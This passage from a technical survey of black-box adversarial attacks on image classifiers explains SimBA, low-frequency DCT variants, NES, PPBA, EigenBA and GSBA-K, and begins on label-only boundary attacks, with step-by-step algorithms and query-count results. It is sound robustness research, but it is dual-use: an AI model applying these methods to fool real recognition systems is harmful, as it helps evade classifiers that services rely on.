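2. Send $x+\delta+\epsilon q$ to the classifier. If the score of the correct class falls, add $\epsilon q$ to $\delta$ and go on to the next pattern.
3. If it does not fall, send $x+\delta-\epsilon q$. If the score falls now, subtract $\epsilon q$ from $\delta$.
4. If neither query lowers the score, leave $\delta$ as it was and discard $q$.

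The attack ends when another class has the highest score, or when it reaches its limit on the number of patterns. A targeted attack works the same way, except that it keeps a change if the target class's score rises.

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.910. Adding the first pattern raises the score to 0.912 and subtracting it lowers the score to 0.907, so the attack keeps the subtraction, having used two queries. Adding the second pattern lowers the score to 0.903, which takes one query. Adding the third pattern gives 0.904 and subtracting it gives 0.905, both higher than 0.903, so the attack discards it after two more queries. It has now used five queries, besides the one for the starting score, and changed two coefficients.

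If the first sign works half the time, the attack needs an average of 1.5 queries per pattern. Guo and colleagues report between 1.4 and 1.5, depending on the images and the classifier.

In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) show that SimBA becomes a known optimisation method, Stochastic Three Points, if it can draw the same pattern more than once and always tries both signs. This method compares the current point with one point on either side and keeps the best. For pixel changes, a smooth loss and small enough steps, they derive an upper bound on the number of steps needed for the expected slope of the loss to fall below a chosen threshold. Even with the most favourable step size, this bound grows with the square of the number of pixel values. It doesn't guarantee that the predicted class will change, so it is little help in estimating how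 many queries a real attack needs.

### Why does the perturbation stay small?

After $T$ patterns, the perturbation is a sum $\delta_T=\sum_t\alpha_t q_t$, in which each $\alpha_t$ is $\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ or, for a discarded pattern, 0. Its squared L2 norm is

$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2=\sum_{t}\sum_{u}\alpha_t\alpha_u\,(q_t\cdot q_u)=\sum_{t}\alpha_t^2\le T\epsilon^2 .$$

The cross terms in the double sum are zero because the patterns are orthonormal, so the norm is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. It equals this value if the attack accepts every step. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the perturbation has norm $0.2\times15=3.0$ after 225 accepted steps.

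The bound depends on drawing patterns without replacement. If the attack added the same pattern twice, that coefficient would change by $2\epsilon$ and contribute $4\epsilon^2$ to the squared norm, whereas two different patterns together contribute $2\epsilon^2$. In the worst case, 225 steps along a single pattern would give a norm of 45.

The step size trades queries against norm. Guo and colleagues found that the average drop in the score is almost proportional to $\epsilon$. Suppose, then, that each accepted step lowers the loss by $c\,\epsilon$ and that the attack needs a total drop of $\Delta$. It needs $\Delta/(c\,\epsilon)$ steps, and the final norm is

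$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{c\,\epsilon}}=\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,\epsilon}{c}} .$$

Doubling the step size halves the number of steps and makes the perturbation about 41% larger.

SimBA has no built-in limit on the perturbation's norm, which matters in comparisons with attacks that have one. In *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) criticise evaluations that run SimBA without a limit and then count every perturbation above some limit as a failure. They instead bring each candidate back within the allowed norm before sending it to the classifier, so the attack can keep searching within the limit.

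### Pixels or cosine waves

In the basic version of SimBA, each pattern in $Q$ is a single pixel value, so a step makes one colour of one pixel brighter or darker by 0.2. In SimBA-DCT, the patterns are low-frequency DCT waves. Both versions use the same step size, acceptance rule and stopping rule.

In principle, the attack can use any orthonormal basis, but most are impractical for large images. A complete basis for 224 by 224 colour images consists of 150,528 patterns with 150,528 values each, or nearly 23 billion numbers. The pixel and DCT bases don't have to be stored, because an attacker can generate each pattern when it is needed.

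Guo and colleagues tested random pixels and low-frequency DCT patterns on ResNet-50. For 73% of the pixels and 98% of the DCT patterns, at least one of adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the correct class's score. A pattern that fails both ways wastes two queries. If a successful pattern takes 1.5 queries on average, 100 pixels take about 164 queries and yield 73 accepted steps, or 2.2 queries per step. For 100 DCT patterns, the total is about 151 queries for 98 steps, or 1.5 per step. The estimate of 164 is somewhat above the average that Guo and colleagues report, so some pixels probably lower the score whichever way they change.

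The effectiveness of the steps depends on how much each pattern lowers the score as well as on the share of patterns that lower it. If the loss were exactly linear, every pattern with a nonzero slope would lower the score with one of its signs, even if only slightly. The score also fell more steeply with $\epsilon$ for DCT patterns than for pixels, as the classifier's sensitivity to low frequencies would suggest.

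SimBA-DCT begins with the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies. Each time it runs out of patterns without success, it adds another 1/32 of the frequencies. If these fractions apply along each side of a 224-pixel image, the first set covers 28 by 28 frequencies in each of three color channels, or 2,352 patterns. The next step extends this to 35 by 35 frequencies and adds 1,323 patterns. At 1.5 queries per pattern, the attack exhausts the first set after about 3,500 queries.

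### How many queries does it need?

Guo and colleagues ran both versions against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. They allowed up to 10,000 patterns per image for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones, with a random target class for each image. They also ran a targeted test on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Patterns | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean L2 norm | Success rate |
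|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | pixels | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | DCT | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| ImageNet, targeted | pixels | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 | 100% |
| ImageNet, targeted | DCT | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | pixels | 322 | 297 | 2.04 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | DCT | 353 | 312 | 2.21 | 100% |

The paper's text and table differ on two results for the DCT attack. The text gives a mean of 1,232 queries for the untargeted version and a failure rate of about 2.5% for the targeted version, where the table implies 3.5%. Neither discrepancy changes the comparison.

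In the untargeted attack on ImageNet, switching from pixels to DCT patterns reduced the median number of queries by 38% and the mean by 23%. The average perturbation also became 23% smaller, but the success rate fell slightly. For one image, SimBA-DCT needed 36 queries. The pixel and DCT versions both used far fewer queries than Bandits-TD, the strongest other score-based attack in the comparison, which averaged 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5% of images.

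The DCT version was also faster on DenseNet-121, where it approached a 100% success rate after 4,000 queries and the pixel version after 6,000. Both attacks needed more queries on Inception v3, where some images took more than 10,000.

Every accepted step has the same length, so the number of steps can also be roughly estimated from the norms. A norm of 3.98 corresponds to about 396 accepted steps and a norm of 3.06 to about 234, so the DCT version took about 40% fewer. This gain is much smaller than the fivefold one estimated from the Carlini-Wagner errors. That estimate uses an average of squares, which a few very effective patterns can dominate. SimBA gives every pattern one step of the same size, so it can benefit only a little from the few most effective ones.

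The share of useful DCT patterns also seems to fall during an attack. If 98% of them stayed useful throughout, the median attack of 582 queries would include about 380 accepted steps and end with a perturbation norm of about 3.9, above the average of 3.06.

People also see a bigger difference between pixel SimBA and SimBA-DCT images than the norms of their perturbations would lead you to expect. In a survey for *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), participants judged 82% of the SimBA-DCT images unaltered or only slightly altered, while more than half of the participants found the changes from pixel SimBA very visible.

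### Why do some images take so long?

In targeted attacks on ImageNet, SimBA-DCT's median query count was 31% lower than the pixel version's, but its mean was 12% higher. It needed fewer queries than the pixel version on most images, but very many on a minority. The averages cover queries until success, so they apparently exclude images on which the attack failed. Counting each failure as 60,000 queries, the maximum for 30,000 patterns, would raise the DCT mean above 10,000.

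Guo and colleagues consider the median more representative for such lopsided distributions, and Lord and colleagues do not report means. The mean still matters to an attacker who has to succeed on every image and pays for each query. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the mean query counts in the table cost $13.24 per image for DCT patterns and $11.85 for pixels. An attacker who can give up on difficult images benefits from the lower median.

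Guo and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because some images may have no adversarial perturbation in the low frequencies. The Carlini-Wagner test gives some reason to doubt this, since that attack succeeded on every image at $r=1/8$, though a targeted attack is harder.

SimBA's own rules may be part of the problem. The attack uses each pattern only once and changes its coefficient by at most 0.2, so the first 2,352 patterns cannot produce a perturbation with a norm above $0.2\sqrt{2352}\approx9.7$. Even if an adversarial image lies only slightly further in the same direction, SimBA cannot reach it with these low-frequency patterns. It has to move on to higher frequencies, where ResNet-50 is usually less sensitive and each step has less effect.

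This happens often in targeted attacks. Even if every pattern took two queries, the median of 4,854 queries would be enough to try 2,427 patterns, so at least about half of the images exhausted the first set. The pixel version never runs out of patterns, because 30,000 pixel values are only a fifth of those available. Its patterns also contain all frequencies, so it can produce perturbations that SimBA-DCT excludes, since with 30,000 patterns SimBA-DCT does not get past the lowest 105 of the 224 frequencies along each side. It is hard to tell how many of the failures come from the low-frequency restriction and how many from the one-step rule without a run that lets the attack revisit its first patterns.

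### No advantage on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the DCT patterns did not help. SimBA-DCT averaged 353 queries, compared with 322 for the pixel version. Its median was also slightly higher, and its perturbations were 8% larger. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of dimensions in 32 by 32 images.

Image size helps explain why both versions needed so few queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many. Under the linear approximation, a random pixel step therefore captures a seven times larger share of the gradient's length on CIFAR-10. But a smaller image does not by itself reduce the advantage of low frequencies over pixels.

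The training data are a better explanation, which is consistent with the nearly equal boundary distances that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Attacking a network trained on shrunken ImageNet pictures, like those of Maiya and colleagues, with both versions of SimBA would distinguish the two explanations.

The CIFAR-10 experiment is also a weak test of the very lowest frequencies. Guo and colleagues did not tune the attack for the smaller images. If they kept the same fractions, the first set held only 4 by 4 frequencies, or 48 patterns, and the attack used them up after about 70 queries. An average attack would then have reached about the ninth of 32 frequencies along each side.

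### What does SimBA leave unused?

SimBA uses very little of the information in each answer. It checks only whether the score fell, not by how much. A coefficient that lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.80 gets the same change of 0.2 as one that lowered it from 0.900 to 0.899, and the attack returns to neither. It also draws each new pattern without using the results of earlier ones. The attack by Li and colleagues, by contrast, records which past steps lowered the loss for each coefficient and favors those steps.

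In an untargeted attack, SimBA also ignores the scores of the other classes, except to check whether one has overtaken the correct class. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) keeps SimBA's steps but switches the goal during the attack, from lowering the score of the correct class to raising the score of one particular wrong class.

The efficiency lost by using equal step sizes depends on how the slopes vary between patterns. For a linear loss, the best perturbation of a given norm changes each coefficient in proportion to its slope. If the slopes follow a bell curve around zero, equal changes to all coefficients achieve about 80% of the largest possible drop in the loss, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 25% larger for the same drop. The difference is greater if a few patterns have much steeper slopes than the rest.

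Guo and colleagues say that a variable step size would likely improve the attack. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes a similar approach in BABIES, an attack that also works in the frequency domain and guides each update with a quadratic curve fitted to the loss.

A longer fixed step can also save many queries if the directions are good. Lord and colleagues tested SimBA-ODS, a variant that takes its directions from the gradients of a substitute network. Raising the step size from 0.2 to 2.0 reduced the median number of queries on ResNet-50 from 91.5 to 11 without lowering the success rate. A step of 2.0 would suit single DCT waves less well, because each accepted step would add as much to the squared norm as 100 steps of 0.2.

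SimBA also treats all the patterns in its current set as equally promising. For the pixel version, *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) changes this by using a substitute network to guide which coordinates to try. Another remedy, which Guo and colleagues themselves suggest, is to look for a better basis. Lord and colleagues tried this by collecting adversarial perturbations from many images and computing the orthonormal patterns that best describe them. These patterns clearly beat single pixels and also beat patterns computed the same way from ordinary images, but overall they did no better than DCT patterns with a well-chosen number of frequencies.

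Lord and colleagues conclude that the DCT is probably close to the limit of how well one fixed basis can do in this kind of search, and that further savings have to come from information about the particular image. Their attack gets this information from a substitute network's gradient at the current image, and it needed a median of 4 queries on ResNet-50. However, the attacker must already have a network similar to the target, and the attack was allowed perturbations with a norm of up to about 12.3, four times SimBA-DCT's average.

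## How can confidence scores guide a search over many coefficients at once?

SimBA-DCT tests one coefficient at a time and uses only the sign of the change in the score. An attacker can instead change hundreds or thousands of coefficients in a single query. Each query still yields only one loss value, so the attacker has to work out which changes affected it.

### Estimating the gradient from random noise

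The natural evolution strategies attack (NES) solves this by averaging. It takes the current perturbation $\delta$, adds $n$ different noise images $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_n$ to it, and sends each result to the classifier. Every noise value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attack then averages the noise images, using the losses as weights:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x+\delta+\eta_i)\,\eta_i .$$

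For small noise the loss is nearly linear, so $\ell(x+\delta+\eta)\approx\ell(x+\delta)+g\cdot\eta$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The constant term $\ell(x+\delta)$ contributes nothing on average, because $\eta$ and $-\eta$ are equally likely. The average of $(g\cdot\eta)\,\eta$ is $\sigma^2 g$, because the noise values are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives $g$. With few samples the constant term adds a lot of random error, but an attacker can cancel it by using every noise image twice, once added and once subtracted.

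The attack takes a step against $\hat g$, brings the perturbation back within its limit and starts again with fresh noise.

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo and colleagues changed only the noise in NES, drawing it from the low-frequency subspace. The average of $(g\cdot\eta)\,\eta$ is then $\sigma^2 Pg$, where $P$ projects onto that subspace, so this version, LF-NES, estimates only the low-frequency part of the gradient.

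They compared the two versions in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet images and a random target class for each. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 and use up to 100,000 queries per image. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| | Pixel noise | Low-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|
| Median queries | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| Mean queries | 31,879 | 17,558 |
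| Success rate | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Mean L2 norm | 6.85 | 6.92 |

Low-frequency noise cut the median number of queries by 44% at almost the same perturbation norm, and the attack succeeded on more images. Guo and colleagues used $r=1/2$ throughout, which keeps a quarter of the coefficients. The earlier alignment calculation implies that this can raise the squared alignment with the gradient at most fourfold, and so make a step at most twice as effective. The 44% cut is a factor of 1.8, close to that limit. A smaller $r$ should then have helped even more, but they found that LF-NES was not very sensitive to $r$. The calculation may not carry over well to an attack that limits the L-infinity norm, because clipping individual pixels puts some high frequencies back into the perturbation.

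Even with the better noise, NES needs many queries. In its own targeted test on a ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT had a median query count less than half that of NES, with a similar perturbation norm and a slightly lower success rate. NES uses a whole batch of queries before each step, while SimBA takes a step with every query it accepts.

Low-frequency noise also works in attacks that reuse earlier estimates. Bandits-T carries its gradient estimate from one step to the next, and Bandits-TD also searches at a lower resolution, with 50 by 50 blocks per colour channel. Li and colleagues replaced the blocks with low-frequency DCT patterns. On ResNet-50, Bandits-T succeeded on 54.1% of images within 2,000 queries, Bandits-TD on 74.7% and the DCT version on 78.3%. On VGG-16 and Inception V3, the DCT version beat Bandits-TD by only 0.9 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the DCT version's advantage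 to its smaller search space. But a coarse grid of blocks also favours slow variation, so most of the improvement over Bandits-T may come from smoothness, which both versions share.

### Does it matter how the samples are weighted?

NES weights each noise image by its loss, but other weightings are possible. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* studies a method that keeps $N$ candidates $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$ and computes a weighted mean of them, the consensus point:

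$$c=\frac{\sum_i x^{(i)}e^{-\alpha f(x^{(i)})}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha f(x^{(i)})}} .$$

Here $f$ is the function to minimise. Candidates with lower $f$ get more weight, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthens this preference. Each candidate moves towards $c$ and receives random noise in proportion to its distance from $c$, so the search narrows as the candidates converge.

In a variant called consensus hopping, the candidates move directly to $c$ and then spread around it with noise of a fixed size. This is nearly the same as NES, since both methods move a central point by a weighted sum of noise images. The paper proves that, with infinitely many samples, both approximate the gradient with comparable errors. The two methods also performed about equally well in the experiments, which suggests that the exact weighting matters little.

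Keeping separate candidates made a bigger difference. The original consensus method beat comparable methods in untargeted attacks on ImageNet and targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but it came last in targeted attacks on ImageNet.

### PPBA keeps a record of what worked

Li and colleagues' Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack (PPBA) takes random steps through the low-frequency coefficients and uses the results to gradually favor moves that tend to lower the loss. It does not estimate a gradient.

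PPBA first uses a projection to reduce the search from an image's 150,528 pixel values to a list $z$ of $m$ coefficients, where $m$ is 1,500 for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception V3. The perturbation is $\delta=A^{T}z$, where the rows of $A$ are orthonormal low-frequency DCT patterns, so $\delta$ and $z$ have the same L2 norm.

In each round, PPBA chooses whether to lower each of the $m$ coefficients by $\rho$, leave it alone or raise it by $\rho$. It applies all $m$ choices together and sends one query. If the margin loss falls, it keeps the whole step; otherwise, it discards it.

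With $m=1{,}500$ and $\rho=0.01$, PPBA's first step changes about 1,000 coefficients and has a length of $0.01\sqrt{1000}\approx0.32$. SimBA-DCT's steps have a length of 0.2, all in one coefficient. Li and colleagues prove that the perturbation's norm after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{m}\,T\rho$, but this bound exceeds their limit of 5 after 13 rounds. PPBA therefore shrinks the perturbation whenever a step would take it over the limit.

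For each coefficient and each move $v$, PPBA counts the successful rounds $e_v$ and the unsuccessful ones $i_v$. All counts start at 1. The success rate of a move and the chance of choosing it next are

$$R_v=\frac{e_v}{e_v+i_v},\qquad P(v)=\frac{R_v}{R_{-\rho}+R_0+R_{\rho}} .$$

For each coefficient, all three rates start at 1/2, so each move has a 1/3 chance. If PPBA raises a coefficient and the loss falls, the rate for raising it becomes 2/3. The three rates then add up to 5/3, so the chance of raising it again is $(2/3)/(5/3)=0.40$. If PPBA then lowers the coefficient and the loss does not fall, the rate for lowering it drops to 1/3.

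| Chance of each move | Lower | Leave | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After a success with "raise" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After a failure with "lower" | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

PPBA records the same success or failure for every coefficient it changed in a round, including those that moved the wrong way. If the loss is linear and all 1,500 slopes are about equally steep, moving one coefficient the right way raises the chance of a successful round from 50% to only about 51.3%. After 300 queries, PPBA has tried each move about 100 times, and the random error in each success rate is still around five percentage points, so the record for a typical coefficient is mostly noise. For a coefficient five times as steep, the chance rises to about 56%, which is easier to detect. PPBA probably learns mainly about a few steep coefficients and otherwise relies on the combined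 effect of many slight biases in how it chooses moves.

The counts also give a success in the first round as much weight as one in the latest round, although the slopes may have changed since then.

### What does the compressed-sensing argument establish?

Li and colleagues justify the projection with compressed sensing, a theory about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. They assume that some optimal perturbation is sparse in the DCT and lies at low frequencies. Their measurement keeps only the first $m$ coefficients, and they show that applying the inverse DCT to these approximately recovers the perturbation.

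The conclusion follows, but the assumption already contains almost all of it. If the perturbation has only low-frequency coefficients, it can be rebuilt from them without compressed sensing. The optimal perturbation is also unknown, so the attacker has no measurements of it and has to search for the coefficients by trial and error. That search doesn't use sparsity either, since PPBA changes about two thirds of its coefficients in the first step. Finally, the theory requires a measurement that roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector, but PPBA's measurement turns any high-frequency pattern into zero.

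Li and colleagues' white-box attack, which succeeded on every image within the subspace, is better support.

The theory does not determine $m$ either. Li and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives a number of dimensions sufficient to preserve the distances between $n$ points, but they could not say what $n$ should be. Preserving distances would also not be enough, since random Gaussian projections do that well and didn't help the attack in the earlier control. So they chose $m$ by experiment, using 100 separate images. With too few coefficients the attack often failed, and with too many it needed more queries. The exact value mattered little between about 500 and 3,000, where success rates stayed within a range of six percentage points on ResNet-50 and four on VGG-16.

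### PPBA against an unguided walk and SimBA-DCT

To test the sampling rule, Li and colleagues also ran PRBA, which is the same random walk except that all three moves are always equally likely. The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L2 limit of 5 and a budget of 2,000 queries. In the last column, each failed attack counts as 2,000 queries.

| Classifier | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, all images |
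|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 87.0% | 604 | 779 |
| ResNet-50 | PRBA | 82.9% | 540 | 790 |
| ResNet-50 | PPBA | 84.8% | 430 | 668 |
| VGG-16 | SimBA-DCT | 88.5% | 563 | 722 |
| VGG-16 | PRBA | 88.5% | 489 | 663 |
| VGG-16 | PPBA | 90.3% | 392 | 548 |
| Inception V3 | SimBA-DCT | 61.2% | 672 | 1,181 |
| Inception V3 | PRBA | 62.1% | 580 | 1,118 |
| Inception V3 | PPBA | 65.3% | 546 | 1,051 |

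Across all images, the sampling rule reduces the number of queries by 15% on ResNet-50, 17% on VGG-16 and 6% on Inception V3. It also raises the success rate by about two or three percentage points. These gains are modest, as expected from such a noisy record. The unguided walk performs about as well as SimBA-DCT, so changing many low-frequency coefficients at random is a reasonable attack even without learning. The gain is smallest on Inception V3, where PPBA has to learn roughly 4,000 coefficients from the same number of queries.

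On ResNet-50, PPBA needs fewer queries than SimBA-DCT on a typical image, but within the 2,000-query limit it succeeds on 22 fewer images out of 1,000. Li and colleagues also report the area under the curve of success against queries, which is highest for PPBA in every comparison. That area is the query limit minus the mean number of queries over all images, so it isn't separate evidence.

The L2 limit makes the comparison less certain. SimBA-DCT doesn't limit the norm itself, and at 1.5 queries per pattern it can take about 1,300 steps within the budget, enough to reach a norm of about 7. Its success rate therefore depends on how perturbations over the limit of 5 are handled. A successful attack takes 604 queries on average, which keeps it below the limit, so only the slower images are affected. But the gap is only 22 images, so those slower images could matter.

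Under an L-infinity limit of 0.05, PPBA succeeds on 96.6% of images on ResNet-50, against 88.4% for SimBA-DCT, and uses 40% fewer queries over all images. This limit is much looser for smooth perturbations, since changing every pixel value by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of about 19. PPBA can take advantage of this because its steps are spread over so many coefficients, whereas SimBA-DCT's success rate hardly changes.

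Li and colleagues also used 50 images to measure how often a step lowered the loss. Throughout the attack, the share stayed above 20% for PPBA and below 20% for Bandits-TD. A random step on a perfectly linear loss would succeed half the time. The shortfall may come partly from the norm limit, because once the perturbation reaches it, each new step also shrinks earlier useful changes.

### EigenBA takes its directions from another network

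PPBA starts every attack with no preference among its coefficients and uses the same DCT patterns for every image. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020) introduces EigenBA, which instead computes new patterns for each image from a substitute network the attacker already has. The substitute needs no further training.

EigenBA uses only the first part of the substitute, which turns an image into a description of 512 numbers. The Jacobian $J$ of this part is a matrix that lists how fast each number changes with each pixel value. A singular value decomposition of $J$ gives perpendicular pixel patterns $q_1,q_2,\dots$ with singular values $\tau_1\ge\tau_2\ge\dots$. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ along $q_i$ changes the description by about $\varepsilon\tau_i$, so steps along the first patterns change it most.

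Suppose the target's score depends on the image only through these 512 numbers, and the attacker has no information about which changes to them would lower it. The average squared slope of the score along $q_i$ is then proportional to $\tau_i^2$, so a pattern with three times the singular value of another has nine times its average squared slope. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the first $K$ patterns are the best choice for $K$ perpendicular changes to the description. Real networks satisfy the first assumption only roughly, so the proof gives a reason to expect EigenBA to work on a similar target, but not a guarantee.

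The rest of the attack follows SimBA but uses these patterns instead of cosine waves. On ImageNet, EigenBA tries 100 patterns, recomputes the Jacobian at the altered image, and continues with new patterns.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 1,000 images in each of four tests. On ImageNet, the target was a ResNet-50 and the substitute was a smaller ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, both networks were ResNet-18s, but the substitute was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes.

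| Test | Attack | Mean queries, successes | Success rate | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | SimBA-DCT | 947 | 98.8% | 3.08 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | EigenBA | 383 | 98.6% | 3.62 |
| ImageNet, targeted | SimBA-DCT | 4,387 | 81.3% | 6.61 |
| ImageNet, targeted | EigenBA | 2,730 | 80.6% | 7.93 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | SimBA-DCT | 437 | 99.8% | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | EigenBA | 95 | 99.8% | 0.47 |
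| CIFAR-10, targeted | SimBA-DCT | 772 | 95.3% | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | EigenBA | 241 | 99.8% | 0.69 |

EigenBA's perturbations on ImageNet are nearly 20% larger than SimBA-DCT's, which exaggerates its advantage in queries there. Under SimBA's trade-off between step size and norm, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the square of the norm. If SimBA-DCT took larger steps and reached EigenBA's norms, it might need around 690 queries in the untargeted test and 3,050 in the targeted one. EigenBA would then save about 44% and 11%, instead of the 60% and 38% in the table. On CIFAR-10, EigenBA needs fewer queries and also makes smaller changes. Its advantage should be largest there, since the DCT helps little against networks trained on CIFAR-10.

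To test how good the substitute has to be, Zhou and colleagues used a copy of the target model on CIFAR-10 as the substitute and set a random share of its parameters to zero. They measured the damage by retraining only the last layer and checking the accuracy. With an intact copy, EigenBA needed 88 queries per image. With 30% of the parameters set to zero, accuracy fell from 89% to 69%, but EigenBA still needed only 195 queries, compared with 440 for SimBA-DCT. With 40% set to zero, it needed 382 queries, and its perturbations were a third larger than SimBA-DCT's. With half set to zero, it needed 700 queries and failed on 8% of the images.

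A mediocre substitute can therefore work better than a fixed basis, but a poor one is worse than using no substitute. The damaged copies still share the target's architecture and many of its parameters, so an unrelated network might lose its advantage over a fixed basis sooner as its quality falls. The more damaged copies were also used with a smaller step size, which accounts for some of the extra queries.

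EigenBA uses fewer queries but more computing time. Each decomposition took about two seconds, and the 1,000 targeted ImageNet attacks took about 100 hours in all. Zhou and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 2 by 2 pixel blocks to keep the matrix manageable, so EigenBA's patterns on ImageNet are also somewhat smooth. In the untargeted test, rounding each image to 8-bit values raised the mean number of queries over all images from 518 to 617. The main results do not include this increase.

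### GSBA-K attacks several classes at once

Some services return a ranked list of labels, and an attacker may want to change more than the first one. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks the top $K$ predictions together. Its untargeted attack pushes the correct class out of the top $K$, and its targeted attack fills the top $K$ with chosen classes, in any order.

GSBA-K combines the weighted noise of NES with a search along the decision boundary, a method previously used mainly in label-only attacks. Starting at the original image, it sends 30 queries with low-frequency noise, weights each noise image by the change in the scores, and takes a long step in the resulting direction. It repeats this until an image meets the attack's goal, then uses a binary search to find the boundary between that image and the original. There it estimates the gradient again and follows a semicircular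 path to a boundary point closer to the original. The number of queries used for the estimate grows in proportion to the square root of the round number.

For an untargeted attack, the weight at the boundary is the $K$th highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. In a targeted attack, noise can raise the score of one target class and lower that of another, so before the attack reaches the boundary, GSBA-K first checks whether the noise raised the lowest target score. If it did, the weight is the number of target scores that rose multiplied by their total rise.

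Reza and colleagues give an example with three target classes whose confidence scores are 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. One noise image raises all three scores by 0.01, so its weight is $3\times0.03=0.09$. Another lowers the first two by 0.01 and raises the third by 0.01, so its weight is $1\times0.01=0.01$. Both images raise the lowest score by the same amount, but the first gets nine times the weight.

The main comparison is with Square Attack, a strong score-based attack that changes square blocks of pixels. Reza and colleagues adapted its loss to several classes and ran both attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images.

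| Goal and L2 limit | $K$ | Query budget | GSBA-K | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 50.4% | 50.7% |
| Untargeted, 2 | 1 | 30,000 | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Untargeted, 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 12.4% | 14.3% |
| Untargeted, 2 | 4 | 30,000 | 92.6% | 66.8% |
| Targeted, 4 | 1 | 5,000 | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Targeted, 4 | 1 | 40,000 | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Targeted, 4 | 4 | 5,000 | 4.3% | 1.4% |
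| Targeted, 4 | 4 | 40,000 | 63.4% | 19.7% |

GSBA-K has no advantage in short untargeted attacks, where it can complete only a few rounds. It is stronger in targeted attacks and at shrinking perturbations over thousands of queries. It also outperformed SimBA-DCT and PPBA for $K=1$, but Reza and colleagues had halved SimBA-DCT's step size and cut PPBA's to a tenth to keep the perturbations small. Smaller steps need more queries, so the comparison doesn't show how those attacks perform at their fastest.

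The gain over Square Attack can't all be due to the DCT, because the two attacks differ in almost every other respect. In another experiment, Reza and colleagues isolated the choice of coefficients by running targeted attacks with $K=2$ on 100 images and varying only the frequency ratio $r$ of the noise. After 8,000 queries, the median norm was 10.30 with all frequencies, 8.47 at $r=1/2$, 5.72 at $r=1/4$ and 6.92 at $r=1/8$. Restricting the noise clearly helped, but with 100 images, the difference between $r=1/4$ and $r=1/8$ could be due to chance.

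The attack still gets much harder as $K$ grows. Even with a generous L2 limit of 20, targeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded on all 100 test images for $K=3$, 69 for $K=10$ and 11 for $K=20$.

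## How do these attacks work when the classifier returns only a label?

Most small changes leave the label as it was, so a single label carries very little information. If a small random change alters the label once in a thousand tries, each query gives the attacker about 0.011 bits, and it takes nearly 90 queries to learn as much as from one yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely.

Labels are much more informative at the decision boundary. About half of all small random changes there leave the image misclassified and half restore the correct class, so each label gives the attacker close to one bit of information. SimBA also learns at most one bit per query, because it checks only whether the score fell. A label-only attacker therefore has to reach the boundary first and then stay near it.

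An attacker can reach the decision boundary with few queries. The attacker starts by adding noise to the original image until the classifier mislabels it or, for a targeted attack, by taking a photo of the chosen class. A binary search along the straight line between this starting image and the original then finds the boundary. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half of the line on which the label changes. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

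But the resulting image is still far from the original. On ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues measured an average L2 distance of 49.4 when they started from Gaussian noise and 55.2 when they started from a random image of another class. To get below 12.27, the limit Guo, Frank and Weinberger set for their label-only attack, the attacker has to shrink the perturbation by about three quarters while keeping the image misclassified.

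*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces the label-only problem to research that predates adversarial images, on removing invisible watermarks with access to a detector that returned only "marked" or "unmarked". That research dates back to 1997 and already used binary search, estimated gradients at the boundary and reduced the number of dimensions.

### The boundary attack and its low-frequency version

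Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the boundary attack in 2017. It takes a random walk along the boundary, and each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw random noise, scale it and add it to the current misclassified image.
2. Pull the result back onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image, so that the perturbation is no larger than before.
3. Shrink the perturbation by a small fraction $\epsilon$.
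4. Keep the new image if the classifier still gets it wrong. Otherwise go back to the old one and draw new noise.
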